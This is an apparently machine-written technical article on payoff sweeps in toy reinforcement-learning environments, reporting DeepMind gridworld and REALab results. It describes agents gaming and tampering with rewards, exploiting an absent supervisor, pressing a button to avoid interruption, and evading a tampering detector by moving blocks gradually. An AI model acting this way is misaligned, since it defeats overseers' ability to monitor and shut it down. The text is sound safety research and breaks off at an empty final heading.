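# Toy reinforcement-learning environments with adjustable exploit rewards: what they show about incentives and learned exploitation

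## What varying the reward for an exploit is meant to test

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, scoring its actions and making higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Programs trained this way sometimes learn an exploit, which is a way to earn the score without doing the job the designer intended. In one kind of experiment, researchers deliberately build an exploit into a very simple environment, set the exact reward for using it, train many programs at each reward setting, and count how many learn to use it.

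A simple case fits on a grid of a few dozen squares. The program loses 1 point per step, and reaching a goal in the far corner gives it 50 points and ends the run. A tile on the way gives x points, a value the experimenter chooses, each time the program steps onto it. The program can cross the tile once and continue to the goal, or it can step off and on again until time runs out. If x is 0, going back wastes steps, but if x is 100, a program that walks straight to the goal misses nearly all the points it could have earned. The goal reward and step penalty are the defaults in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments from the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the tile resembles the arrow tiles in that set's boat race.

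### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that acts. At each time step it is in some state, which on the grid means its square and the number of steps left. It then takes an action, which is a move left, right, up or down. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. An episode is one run from the starting square, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, which happens after 100 steps in DeepMind's grids.

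Reward is the number that arrives after each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with the later ones marked down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99, so a goal worth 50 counts for about 45 when it is ten steps away and about 18 when it is a hundred steps away. γ therefore affects how a nearby tile compares with a distant goal. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy, and an optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach from the start. These definitions don't assume that the agent wants anything. Training moves the agent toward an optimal policy but often stops short of one.

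### Observed reward and the performance function

Training uses an observed reward, which usually measures only roughly what the designer cares about. In a toy environment, the designer can write down what they care about as a second score, which Leike and colleagues call the performance function and hide from the agent. In their boat race, the agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the performance function counts clockwise motion around the track minus counter-clockwise motion. An agent that shuttles back and forth over one arrow tile collects as much reward as one that races, but makes no progress around the track. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to shuttle, which counts as success by the observed reward alone.

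The agent could not know that going back and forth is the wrong way to earn 3 points, and the DeepMind researchers raise this objection themselves. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, the plain-language account of the same work, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) call the poor results unsurprising because nobody designed these agents to deal with such problems. "Exploit" therefore refers here to a mismatch between what the designer rewarded and what the designer wanted, without implying anything about how the agent came to behave that way.

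In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, as in the boat race. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) also makes this distinction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of tampering in a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. Two squares hold the reward function's weights for diamonds and rocks, and the agent can flip a weight between −1 and +1 by standing on its square. The policy with the highest observed reward sets both weights to +1 and then pushes everything into the goal area.

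The boundary between reward gaming and tampering depends on interpretation, as Everitt and colleagues admit. The mathematics of the grid doesn't mark those two squares as part of a reward function, so the designer has to declare that they are. Another of DeepMind's grids pays the agent for tomato plants that look watered, and lets it put a bucket over its head that makes all of them look watered. Leike and colleagues classified this as reward gaming. But the bucket changes what the reward function reads, which makes it tampering under Everitt and colleagues' division, and that seems the better classification. The distinction makes no difference to a learning algorithm, which learns from the reward its actions bring, and an experimenter can set the reward for either kind of exploit.

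### The reasoning behind a payoff sweep

An agent that fails at a task may simply be broken. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "pure malfunction" for a system that stops working as intended without being misaligned, such as when certain prompts made the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce anomalous responses. Agents can also malfunction in gridworlds. In DeepMind's lava world, the agent trains with a lava lake in one position and is then tested with the lake's edge moved by one cell. Both of DeepMind's algorithms behaved erratically, running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for an entire episode. This behavior brought them no reward, and their average returns were below −70.

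Suppose the agent on the grid has a faulty sensor that makes it misread its position and step back onto the reward tile one time in twenty. That rate should stay the same whether the tile's reward is 0, 3 or 100. If the agent instead goes back because training has favoured whatever raises the return, it should do so more often as the tile's reward increases.

Researchers train agents at many values of x, keep everything else the same, and plot how often the agents learn the exploit against the exploit payoff, which is the reward the exploit earns minus any reward deducted for using it. This set of training runs is a payoff sweep, and the plot is a response curve. If exploitation is a malfunction, the curve should be flat. If the agents are perfect optimizers, it should be a step: no runs show exploitation below the break-even payoff, where the exploit and the task earn equal return, and all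 runs show it above that point. Real learners should produce a more gradual rise.

The idea has a basis in the theory of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a strip of three icy squares. Because the ice is slippery, the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and to the left with probability 0.1, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. Reversing the odds on the cheese swaps these percentages. If the mouse learns of the change through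 repeated trials and then chooses left, there is good reason to think that it had been choosing right because of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues call this kind of adaptation a "test for goal-directed influence". A payoff sweep is a closely related test in which the experimenter changes the amount of cheese but not its location.

A trained policy is frozen, so it would behave the same if the experimenter raised x after training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the whole training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. Payoff sweeps train new agents at every value of x, so they measure how the training process responds. The resulting response curve can't show that any single trained agent weighs payoffs when it acts.

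An error can be consistent without an objective behind it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of AI models into bias, which stays the same over repeated attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and expect failures dominated by variance to resemble industrial accidents. This is sensible as a first approximation, but a sensor that always misreads the same square would also produce a perfectly consistent error. Repeating the run would never reveal that the sensor was the cause, whereas changing the reward for the error might.

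### Two assumptions

The inference from the curve needs two things to hold. The first is that nothing else changes along with the exploit's reward, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. For one of their algorithms, A2C, Leike and colleagues divided every reward by the largest reward the environment could give in a single step. In the grid with the 50-point goal, this scaling would make the goal worth roughly 1 in training when the tile gives 3, but only about 0.5 when the tile gives 100. Raising the tile's reward would therefore also lower the goal's reward in training. This matters because the scale of rewards affects learning. In their reward-modeling paper, Leike and colleagues list rewards of the wrong order of magnitude among the reasons why agents end up with behaviour their reward function does not favour.

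Counting exploits per episode can mislead in the same way. An agent that loops on a tile never reaches the goal, so its episodes last longer, and the count rises partly because the agent has more steps in which to exploit. Counting exploits per step avoids this and may give a rather different curve.

The second assumption is that the learner can find the exploit. An agent that never steps back onto the tile during training never experiences x, so its response curve will be flat at zero whatever the value of x. That result reflects the agent's exploration and doesn't show whether it optimizes. Exploration is difficult even in tiny environments. Rainbow explored by making random moves, which "AI Safety Gridworlds" describes as inefficient in a gridworld, and the paper's agents needed quite a bit of tuning to maximize even the visible reward.

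Even after a model discovers an exploit, its behaviour may not respond to the size of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs in which language models could earn a bonus of 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 through a shortcut built into the grading. In one setting, the shortcut took about 140 training steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the models' outputs, whatever the size of the bonus, although a larger bonus did make the learning signal build up faster before the shortcut had taken hold. The models learned the shortcut by optimizing the reward, not through a malfunction, so a flat response to reward size is weak evidence of a malfunction. A researcher who finds a flat response has to check exactly which part of the learning process didn't vary with the reward.

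### Why the environments are so small

On a grid of at most ten squares by ten, with four possible moves, a computer can work out the best policy exactly. It calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. The experimenter can then tell, before training any agents, whether the exploit or the task earns more at each value of x, which is normally impossible in a large system. This matters because what the learner does can differ from what the reward favours. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) included one set of training runs that differed only in the penalty for an exploit, and some agents failed the task at penalties where the best policy still completed it. Without the calculation, those agents would have seemed to be successfully optimizing a bad reward.

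Small runs also take little compute, so researchers can repeat them. Training involves chance, and two agents trained at the same x can end up behaving differently, so researchers train many agents with different random numbers and call each independent run a seed. Leike and colleagues used 20 seeds for each agent and dropped the worst-performing quarter to steady their averages. That seems acceptable for a demonstration, but the result of a payoff sweep is the number of runs that learn the exploit, and discarding runs by performance would distort that count. Twenty seeds is also a small sample. If 11 of 20 runs learn the exploit, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 32% to 77%, which is too wide to distinguish neighbouring payoffs unless the curve is steep.

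In a toy environment, the experimenter can set the reward for an exploit to any value, including a negative one. Nobody can do that with a shortcut discovered in a deployed product. A simple grid also removes many other possible explanations for a difference between two runs, which was one of DeepMind's reasons for using grids.

The grids leave out problems that come from complexity. Leike and colleagues offer them as minimal checks: an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten board is unlikely to be safe in environments that are harder to test, but good behaviour on the board does not prove that a problem is absent. Varying the payoff leaves a separate logical gap that simplifying the environment cannot close. An agent that optimizes for reward should exploit more as the payoff rises, but the experimenter wants to infer optimization from that increase. Larger payoffs can also produce larger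 training updates, which might cause the same increase. Whether a response to payoff identifies optimization has to be judged from the sweep results.

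## Small environments and the settings that fix what an exploit pays

DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds are the natural place to start, because each contains a number, sometimes two or three, that sets the exploit's reward. Anyone running a payoff sweep must first find that number, which isn't always the obvious one. DeepMind did not build the gridworlds for such sweeps and kept each exploit's reward fixed.

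### Five exploits at fixed prices

In all the grids below, the agent observes the whole board at every step as a matrix in which each number represents the contents of one cell.

In the boat race, the agent loses 1 point per step. An agent that shuttles over one arrow tile collects 3 points on every second step, so it nets 3 − 2 = 1 point per two steps, or 50 points in an episode of 100 steps. A racing agent crosses arrow tiles just as often and earns the same 50. Sweeping the arrow reward therefore wouldn't change the relative incentive to shuttle, because raising it from 3 to 30 would increase both returns by the same amount. A higher return can't explain why A2C and Rainbow learned to shuttle. A loop of two squares is probably easier to learn than a lap. An experimenter could make the incentive adjustable by deducting a chosen number of points whenever the agent leaves an arrow tile backwards.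 Racing agents never do this, so the deduction would lower only the return from shuttling.

In the tomato environment, the agent waters plants by walking onto them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. If the agent stands in the bucket's square, all the plants look watered, so it gets the maximum reward at every step. The bucket's advantage over honest watering is therefore the average number of plants that are dry when an agent waters diligently, which depends on the drying rate. At 0%, an agent that had watered every plant once would get as much reward per step as one using the bucket. A higher drying rate makes the exploit more attractive, even though the reward for using the bucket stays the same.

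The absent supervisor environment offers a short route to the goal over a yellow tile. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and nothing otherwise. The designer wants the agent to take the long route every time. But the agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so it can avoid the penalty by taking the long route in those episodes and still use the exploit in the rest. When the supervisor is absent, the exploit earns 1 point for each step that the short route saves, whatever the size of the penalty. The 50% only affects how much practice the agent gets at each case. If the designer hid the supervisor from the agent, both numbers would matter. Stepping on the tile would lose the agent 15 points on average, so the short route would score higher only if it saved more than 15 steps.

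In the off-switch environment, the agent loses 1 point per step and has to pass a square that, half the time, holds it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption, but reaching it lengthens the route. Leike and colleagues want an agent that is indifferent to the interruption and leaves the button alone. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the button adds 4. Without the button, half the episodes return 50 − 10 = 40 and the other half return −100, for an average of −30. With the button, every episode returns 36. The exploit therefore raises the average return by 66 points, a gain that depends mainly on the probability of interruption. If that probability were below about 3%, pressing the button would lower the average return.

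A fifth environment puts a box in the agent's way. The quick route pushes the box down to where the agent can't retrieve it, while a longer route pushes it to the right and leaves it movable. The performance function deducts 5 points for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. The agent never receives these deductions, so changing them would alter only the evaluation. The agent again benefits from the exploit only by saving steps.

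The suite's other four environments test robustness, and in them the observed reward and the performance function agree. One of the four includes a flask of whisky worth 5 points.

DeepMind's published training runs for the suite are now mostly of historical interest. Leike and colleagues trained 20 seeds each of A2C and Rainbow for 1 million steps in every environment, using small networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. Both algorithms learned to shuttle in the boat race, take the short route when the supervisor was absent, push the box wherever was quickest and stay in the bucket. They differed only at the off-switch, where A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow ignored it, giving up a large reward by the numbers above. The theory of the two algorithms predicts this difference, but it appeared only because the researchers made Rainbow learn from the action that the interruption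 forced on it instead of the action it had proposed. A small detail of the code can therefore matter more than the size of a reward in determining whether an algorithm learns to pursue it.

Because each exploit's payoff was fixed, the baselines show that two algorithms learn most of these exploits at those payoffs, but not whether either would have stopped exploiting at lower ones.

### Rewards that pass through objects

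Except for the bucket, these exploits don't tamper with the reward process. Two later designs let the agent tamper with it, which makes the reward from an exploit harder to determine.

In the grid with rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues calculate the reward at each step as

reward = w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where the two w's are the weights that the agent can flip. Another square, which stands for the user, resets the weights to the intended +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The episode begins with the reward function the wrong way round, paying for rocks, so an agent that does what the designer wants has to visit the user before it does anything else.

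The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. With the intended weights, the agent can earn at most 1 point per step. With both weights at +1 and all three objects in the goal area, it earns 3 points per step. Tampering therefore gains 2 points for each step left after the agent has changed the weights and moved the objects, minus the reward it loses while doing so. An experimenter can increase the total gain by adding rocks or lengthening the episode. Flipping a weight earns nothing while the goal area is empty, so a learner has to connect the flip with rewards that arrive many steps later. Everitt and colleagues reason about optimal agents, so they establish which policy earns the most but not whether a learner would find it.

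*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D simulation platform, also from DeepMind, that removes the reward channel. The agent has a first-person view and moves around rooms collecting apples. It reads its reward from the distance along one axis between two movable blocks, a base block and an offset block. At each step, the software writes the true reward by placing the offset block at the matching distance from the base block's original position. If the agent pushes the offset block, the software corrects its position at the next step, so the false reward lasts one step. If the agent moves the base block, every later reading is wrong by the distance the block moved.

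In the main task, each small apple is worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The reward for tampering depends on how far the agent can carry a block, and Kumar and colleagues report that it is much larger than the reward from apples.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) counted an episode as tampering if the reading differed from the true reward by more than 10 at any point. A standard reinforcement-learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent that received its reward directly from the simulator crossed the same threshold in 6% of episodes and earned 14.8.

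Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to arise from the ordinary physics of the room, not from rules added for the purpose. This makes REALab a more convincing model of tampering, since the agent can push a block in ways that nobody planned for, but it also makes REALab less suited to a payoff sweep, because no line of code sets the reward for tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove that a threshold exists in a simplified case, where the agent looks only one step ahead and learns from a supervisor's ratings of its actions. Suppose that reaching a certain state adds L to the observed rating, and that some action makes this state more likely by D than the best honest action does. The agent does better with that action once L exceeds the approval it gives up, divided by D. In REALab, L was very large. An experimenter could make L adjustable by clipping the reading from the blocks at a chosen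 maximum and varying that maximum.

### Five things to adjust

These environments differ a lot on the surface, but the settings behind their payoffs come down to five. Let r be the reward per use of the exploit, c the cost per use, F a penalty that arrives with probability q, and n the number of uses in an episode. The exploit payoff over the episode is then, on average,

n × (r − c − qF)

and the agent has to weigh it against V, the return from the honest alternative.

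The reward per use is the easiest setting to change. In the grid with the repeatable tile, it is x. The drawback of each use is usually the extra steps it takes, such as the detour to the off-switch button.

Penalties are harder to control, because something has to trigger them, and the agent can partly influence q, the probability that a penalty applies. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, deducted reward in proportion to its estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that probability passed 50%. The detector cut short 98% of episodes when tested on a standard agent it had not been trained on. A new agent trained against the detector tampered in 84% of episodes. In 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the cut-off, by spinning between the two blocks and moving each of them a little at a time. The penalty mainly changed how the agent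 tampered. A gridworld can avoid this problem by drawing a random number to decide whether the penalty applies, which fixes q whatever the agent does.

An exploit's total reward also depends on how many times the agent can use it. A two-step loop fits 50 times into an episode of 100 steps, so rewarding every visit to a tile instead of only the first can multiply the total reward from the tile by 50 with x unchanged. Farming means repeating a rewarded event like this without making progress on the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues that designers often misjudge how small rewards add up, and gives the example of a racing agent that circles through checkpoints forever instead of finishing. It also argues that correcting the reward on only a few transitions may be enough to restore good behaviour.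 The grid has just one such transition, the step back onto the tile. Capping how often that step is rewarded is as good a way to set the exploit's total reward as changing x.

The last setting is V, which covers the 50 points at the goal, the tomatoes' drying rate and the large apple. Lowering V makes an exploit relatively better without changing the exploit itself, which is useful when an experimenter suspects that the learner reacts badly to large rewards.

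A perfect optimizer would behave the same way whichever of the five settings changed, as long as the same policy remained the best. A learner's behavior can depend on which setting changed. For example, an expected reward of 30 points can come as one reward of 30, ten rewards of 3, or a 50% chance of 60, and each gives the learner quite different data. A sweep should therefore change one setting at a time and report which one.

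### What else changes with the payoff

A sweep that varies only x, the exploit's reward, also changes other things, most obviously the total scale of reward. In REALab, successful tampering produced returns roughly 300 times larger than those in the version with a secure reward. Uesato and colleagues believe that this made training unstable. Tampering rates varied by 20% across three seeds of the standard agent, against less than 3% for the other agents. Had they varied the exploit's reward, larger rewards would have both strengthened the incentive to tamper and made training less stable, and the resulting curve would have mixed the two effects.

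The learning algorithms also have limits. Rainbow estimates a probability distribution over the return from each action, and Leike and colleagues capped this distribution at 50, which was sensible for grids where the goal reward is 50. But the repeatable tile can push returns above that cap. With the step penalty and their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that starts next to the tile and steps on and off it for 100 steps gets a discounted return above 50 once the tile's reward, x, exceeds about 3.6. Above that, Rainbow can't distinguish a tile reward of 10 from one of 1,000, because both returns sit at the cap. The response curve would go flat there, and someone who hadn't read the configuration file might conclude that the agent had stopped responding to larger rewards. With A2C, the problem is reward scaling, which shrinks the goal reward as x grows.

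Episode length also affects how many episodes an agent gets. In a million training steps, an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps gets 100,000 episodes, while one that loops until the 100-step limit gets 10,000. An agent that starts to exploit therefore has fewer chances to stumble on the goal again, which could keep it exploiting for reasons unrelated to the exploit's reward. One remedy is to run every episode to step 100 and let the agent stay at the goal without penalty once it arrives.

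Changing x also changes how often the agent receives positive rewards. When x is 0, the agent loses a point at every step until it happens to find the goal, but when x is 3 and the tile is near the start, it gets positive feedback within a few moves. Some of the rise in exploitation between these two settings could come from earlier and more frequent feedback rather than from a larger total reward. An experimenter can check this by holding the total fixed and varying only the number of rewards it is split into.

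### Control runs

The first control keeps the action available but removes its reward. On the grid, this means setting x to 0 and counting how often trained agents still step back onto the tile. In REALab, the control is the agent with the secure reward. Its blocks get out of place 6% of the time, even though it gains nothing from moving them. Without that baseline, it would be unclear how much of the 78% is due to incentive. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in order, since random exploration can also move a block. They therefore recommend comparing against a baseline agent.

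Uesato and colleagues also built a subtler version, decoupled approval, though they meant it as a remedy rather than a control. The supervisor rates an action that the algorithm draws separately from the one the agent takes. Tampering still corrupts the rating, but the rating applies to the separately drawn action, so the tampering action gets no special credit for it. For one of their algorithms, this cut tampering from 18% of episodes to 6%, the same as with the secure reward. Decoupled approval is close to ideal as a control because it keeps the blocks and the corruption and removes only the link between the tampering action and its reward. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a simple equivalent would be to start both weights at +1 and remove the user square, so that flipping a weight can only lose reward.

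Another control attaches the same reward to a legitimate action. The experimenter assigns x to a tile that the agent must cross to complete the task, and counts how many agents learn to cross it at each value of x. If that curve has the same shape as the exploit's curve, the learner responds to reward in general, and the exploit needs no separate explanation. The boat race has this comparison built in, because the arrow tiles give racers and shuttlers the same reward. The comparison shows that the preference for shuttling is not a response to the size of that reward.

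It also helps to train agents with the exploit removed entirely, for instance by putting a wall around the tile. If a fair number of them still fail the task, failures in the main sweep are poor evidence of exploitation. These runs also measure the return this learner actually gets without the exploit, which may be well below what the best policy would get.

None of these directly addresses reward scale. An easy way to study it is to multiply every reward in the environment, including the step penalty, by the same factor. The best policy stays the same, so any change in the exploit rate must come from the learner.

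### How many seeds

A payoff sweep counts the runs that learn an exploit at each reward level, and it is often reasonable to classify each run as either learning the exploit or not. Uesato and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times each in an environment with two states and two actions, one of which corrupted the feedback, and each run settled on one action or the other. The runs started from different random values, which determined the outcome for one algorithm variant that settled on the intended action in 15% of runs.

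Twenty runs would have given a poor estimate of that rate. They would have produced about three exploiters, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 in 20 is 3% to 38%. Even with no exploiters in 20 runs, the interval reaches 17%, because at a true rate of 17%, a set of 20 runs would contain no exploiters about one time in forty. For zero exploiters in n runs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

| Runs at one payoff | Upper limit if no run exploits | 95% interval if half the runs exploit |
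|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 27% to 73% |
| 50 | 7% | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 40% to 60% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 44% to 56% |

Comparing two payoffs takes more runs. An experimenter needs roughly 80 runs at each payoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between exploit rates of 20% and 40% of runs. Testing ten payoffs then takes 800 runs, not counting controls. This is feasible with small networks on a ten-by-ten grid. In REALab, where Uesato and colleagues trained each standard agent for 24 hours, the same sweep would take 800 days of training time, which partly explains why they used two seeds for most of their results.

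They evaluated each trained agent over 5,000 episodes, which measures very precisely how often that agent tampers per episode. Estimating how often training produces such an agent would take more seeds, because the sample size for that question is two no matter how many episodes each agent runs.

Experimenters can save some runs by putting most of their seeds near the payoff where the curve climbs. Far below and far above that payoff, a modest number is enough, as long as the controls are in place. On a small grid, they can calculate in advance roughly where the climb should occur.

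## Calculating when an exploit pays better than the task

The calculation begins by splitting a policy's return into two parts:

J = T + b·d

Here b is the payoff for using the exploit once, d is the average number of times the policy uses the exploit in an episode, and T is everything else the policy earns or loses, such as the goal reward and the step penalty. On the grid with the repeatable tile, b is the tile's reward. Raising b without changing the policy leaves T and d unchanged.

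This split works for any ordinary reward function. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the return as a sum over every state and action. Each term is the reward for taking that action in that state, multiplied by the average number of times the policy does so, called the visit count. Because the return is linear in the visit counts, an experimenter can add up the counts for the steps that use the exploit and call the total d. If the agent discounts future rewards, a visit after t steps counts as only γᵗ of a visit, both in the return and in d.

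### Why an optimal agent never exploits less at a higher payoff

Take two payoffs, b₁ and a higher one, b₂. Policy 1 is optimal at b₁ and has T₁ and d₁. Policy 2 is optimal at b₂ and has T₂ and d₂. Then:

1. T₁ + b₁d₁ ≥ T₂ + b₁d₂, because policy 1 is optimal at b₁.
2. T₂ + b₂d₂ ≥ T₁ + b₂d₁, because policy 2 is optimal at b₂.
3. b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ ≥ b₁d₂ + b₂d₁, from adding the two lines and cancelling T₁ and T₂.
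4. (b₂ − b₁)(d₂ − d₁) ≥ 0, from rearranging.

Since b₂ is larger than b₁, d₂ can't be smaller than d₁. Economists use the same argument to show that a profit-maximizing firm never supplies less of a good when its price rises.

The proof assumes only that, for any given policy, T and d do not depend on b, and that the agent has the same policies to choose from at both payoffs. The environment can be random, and the policies can be limited to those a small neural network can represent.

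The proof also covers an entropy bonus, an extra reward that many algorithms, including A2C, give a policy for keeping its actions random. The bonus depends on the policy's action probabilities and not on b, so it is part of T. With an entropy bonus, the best policy mixes its actions, and d usually rises smoothly with b instead of jumping, but it still never falls as b increases.

The first two lines of the proof together imply a stricter test. When an optimal agent exploits more at b₂ than at b₁, the amount of T it gives up per extra use lies between b₁ and b₂. Suppose agents trained at a payoff of 1 never exploit and have a T of 40, while agents trained at a payoff of 3 exploit 45 times per episode and have a T of −50. The second group gave up 90 points for 45 uses, or 2 points per use, which is consistent with both groups being optimal. If they had given up 5 points per use, they would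 have done better by never exploiting. The response curve would still have risen, so a rising curve alone doesn't show that the agents are optimal.

A falling curve is more informative because, if the fall is too large to be chance, either the agents aren't maximizing their objective or something other than b changed between the runs. More training might fix the first problem, but the second is a fault in the experiment.

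The reward scaling that Leike and colleagues used for A2C is a good example of how the second problem can arise. If M is the largest single-step reward, by which they divide all the others, and β is the weight of the entropy bonus, then maximizing

(T + b·d)/M + β × entropy

is the same as maximizing

T + b·d + βM × entropy.

Once the exploit gives more reward than anything else on the grid, M grows with b. Raising b then also makes random behaviour more valuable, so the proof no longer applies. An agent could exploit less when the exploit reward is higher and still be maximizing its algorithm's objective.

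The proof covers d, but not every exploit rate an experimenter might plot. Suppose one exploit tile lies on the 10-step route to the goal, visiting a second tile would add 20 steps, and each tile gives its reward only once. When b exceeds 20, the best policy visits both tiles, exploiting twice in 30 steps instead of once in 10. This doubles d but lowers the exploit rate per step from 10% to about 7%. Counting exploits per step corrects for longer episodes, as described earlier, but the resulting curve can fall as b rises.

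Discounting creates a similar problem. With γ = 0.99, two uses near the end of a 100-step episode together count for about three quarters of one use at the start. A higher payoff can therefore move an optimal agent from two late uses to one early one, which raises the discounted count, as proved, but lowers the raw count.

### A loop and a goal

Suppose that on the grid with the repeatable tile, the 50-point goal is 10 steps away. At a cost of 1 point per step, walking straight there returns 40. The tile is next to the starting square, so an agent that steps on and off it collects b every second step. If the episode lasts H steps, looping for all of it returns

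(H/2)·b − H

and this equals 40 when

b = 2 + 80/H.

The exploit breaks even with the task when the reward per loop is 2 + 80/H, where H is the number of steps in the episode. The 2 offsets the penalty for the two steps in each loop, and 80/H is the goal's 40 points divided among H/2 loops. The break-even reward is 2.8 for H = 100 and 6 for H = 20. It is higher in the shorter episode because the agent has less time to make up for the missing goal reward.

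An optimal agent that has to choose between these two policies has a step-shaped response curve. For H = 100, it looks like this:

```
exploit uses
per episode

  50 |            +--------------------
     |            |
     |            |
     |            |
   0 |------------+
     +------------+-------------------->  b
     0           2.8
```

At exactly 2.8 the two policies tie, and an optimal agent can choose either or mix them.

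This calculation assumes that the agent can't reach the goal after looping, for instance because a door closes when it first steps on the tile. Without the door, the agent can loop for 90 steps and then walk to the goal. Each loop earns b and loses 2 points in step penalties, so looping first is worthwhile once b exceeds 2, whatever the length of the episode. The curve then jumps twice, from 0 to 45 uses at b = 2 and from 45 to 50 at b = 10, where using the last 10 steps for five more loops earns as much as reaching the goal.

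At payoffs between 2 and 10, an optimal agent spends nine tenths of the episode farming the tile and still reaches the goal. An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent reached the goal would miss this exploitation and put the break-even payoff at 10 instead of 2.

The break-even payoff also depends on what the agent can observe. DeepMind's agents see the board but no clock, so they can't detect when 90 steps have passed. A deterministic policy without a clock or memory must do the same thing every time it is on the starting square, so it either loops forever or never loops, and its break-even payoff is 2.8 even without the door. A random policy that leaves the loop with probability one half each time it returns to the starting square loops once on average and practically never runs out of time, so it gains from looping at any payoff above 2.

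Discounting moves these payoffs again, and experimenters can easily overlook it. Leike and colleagues apply no discount in the environment, so their reported returns are plain sums, but their agents learn with γ = 0.99. For H = 100, the payoffs at which the best policy changes are:

| What changes | No discount | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loops instead of going to the goal (door closes) | 2.8 | 3.1 |
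| The agent loops first, then goes to the goal (no door) | 2 | 2.7 |
| The agent never goes to the goal (no door) | 10 | 9.5 |

With the door in place and a payoff of 3, looping returns 50 points without discounting, and the goal returns 40. A discounting agent that goes to the goal is still maximizing its discounted return, because the goal's reward arrives early while the loop's accumulates slowly. Someone comparing only the undiscounted totals could conclude that the agent is passing up reward, or even that it prefers the intended task.

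### Two published gridworlds

The boat race has no single break-even payoff because shuttling and racing tie at every arrow reward. In the code that Leike and colleagues released, the track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and arrow tiles alternate with plain ones, so a lap takes 8 steps and crosses four arrows. Shuttling over one arrow for 8 steps also enters it four times, but the performance function gives the lap 8 and the shuttling 0. In an episode of 100 steps, both policies have T = −100 and d = 50, where d counts entries onto arrow tiles. Both also collect their rewards on the same steps (the first, the third, the fifth and so on), so discounting doesn't break the tie.

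There are many more ties than these two. After each arrow tile, the agent can go forward to the next plain square or back to the last one, and either way it can enter an arrow tile on the following step. An episode contains 50 such choices, so 2⁵⁰ action sequences earn the same maximum return, and only one of them goes forward every time. An agent that chose at random after every arrow would average 50 on the performance function, half a perfect racer's score. Both racing and the dithering that Leike and colleagues observed are therefore compatible with optimal behaviour.

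The tie depends on the number of arrow tiles. With one fewer arrow, a lap would cross three arrows in 8 steps, while shuttling would still enter one arrow four times. Shuttling would then earn one extra arrow reward every 8 steps, and raising the arrow reward would increase that advantage. An experimenter could therefore sweep the exploit's payoff in the boat race by deleting one tile and varying the arrow reward.

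In the absent supervisor environment, payoff does decide between the routes. The short route over the yellow tile takes 3 steps and the long route takes 9. With the 30-point penalty included, the returns are:

| Supervisor | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, and the agent can see this | 47 | 41 |
| Present, and the agent can see this | 17 | 41 |
| Hidden from the agent, present half the time | 32 on average | 41 |

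When the agent can see whether the supervisor is there, taking the short route only when the supervisor is absent earns 44 on average, against 41 for always taking the long route. The performance function deducts 30 points for the short route whether or not the supervisor is there, so it gives this policy only 29. When the agent can't see whether the supervisor is there, the best policy is always to take the long route, even though the rewards are unchanged. The penalty is larger than it needs to be in this case. If the hidden supervisor is present half the time, any penalty above 12 is enough, and with a penalty of 30, the supervisor needs to be present in just over 20% of episodes.

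Now suppose an experimenter adds a bonus b for the first visit to the yellow tile and tests a range of values. If the supervisor is hidden, an optimal agent switches to the short route in every episode once b exceeds 9. If the supervisor is visible, the agent takes the short route in unsupervised episodes when b is above −6 and in supervised ones when b is above 24. Its exploit rate therefore stays at 50% across the 30 points between those thresholds. The agent is choosing the best route every time, but someone who pooled all the episodes might conclude that it was ignoring the payoff or behaving at random. Plotting supervised and unsupervised episodes separately would show the exploit rate jumping from 0% to 100% at each threshold.

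### The Snake addiction study

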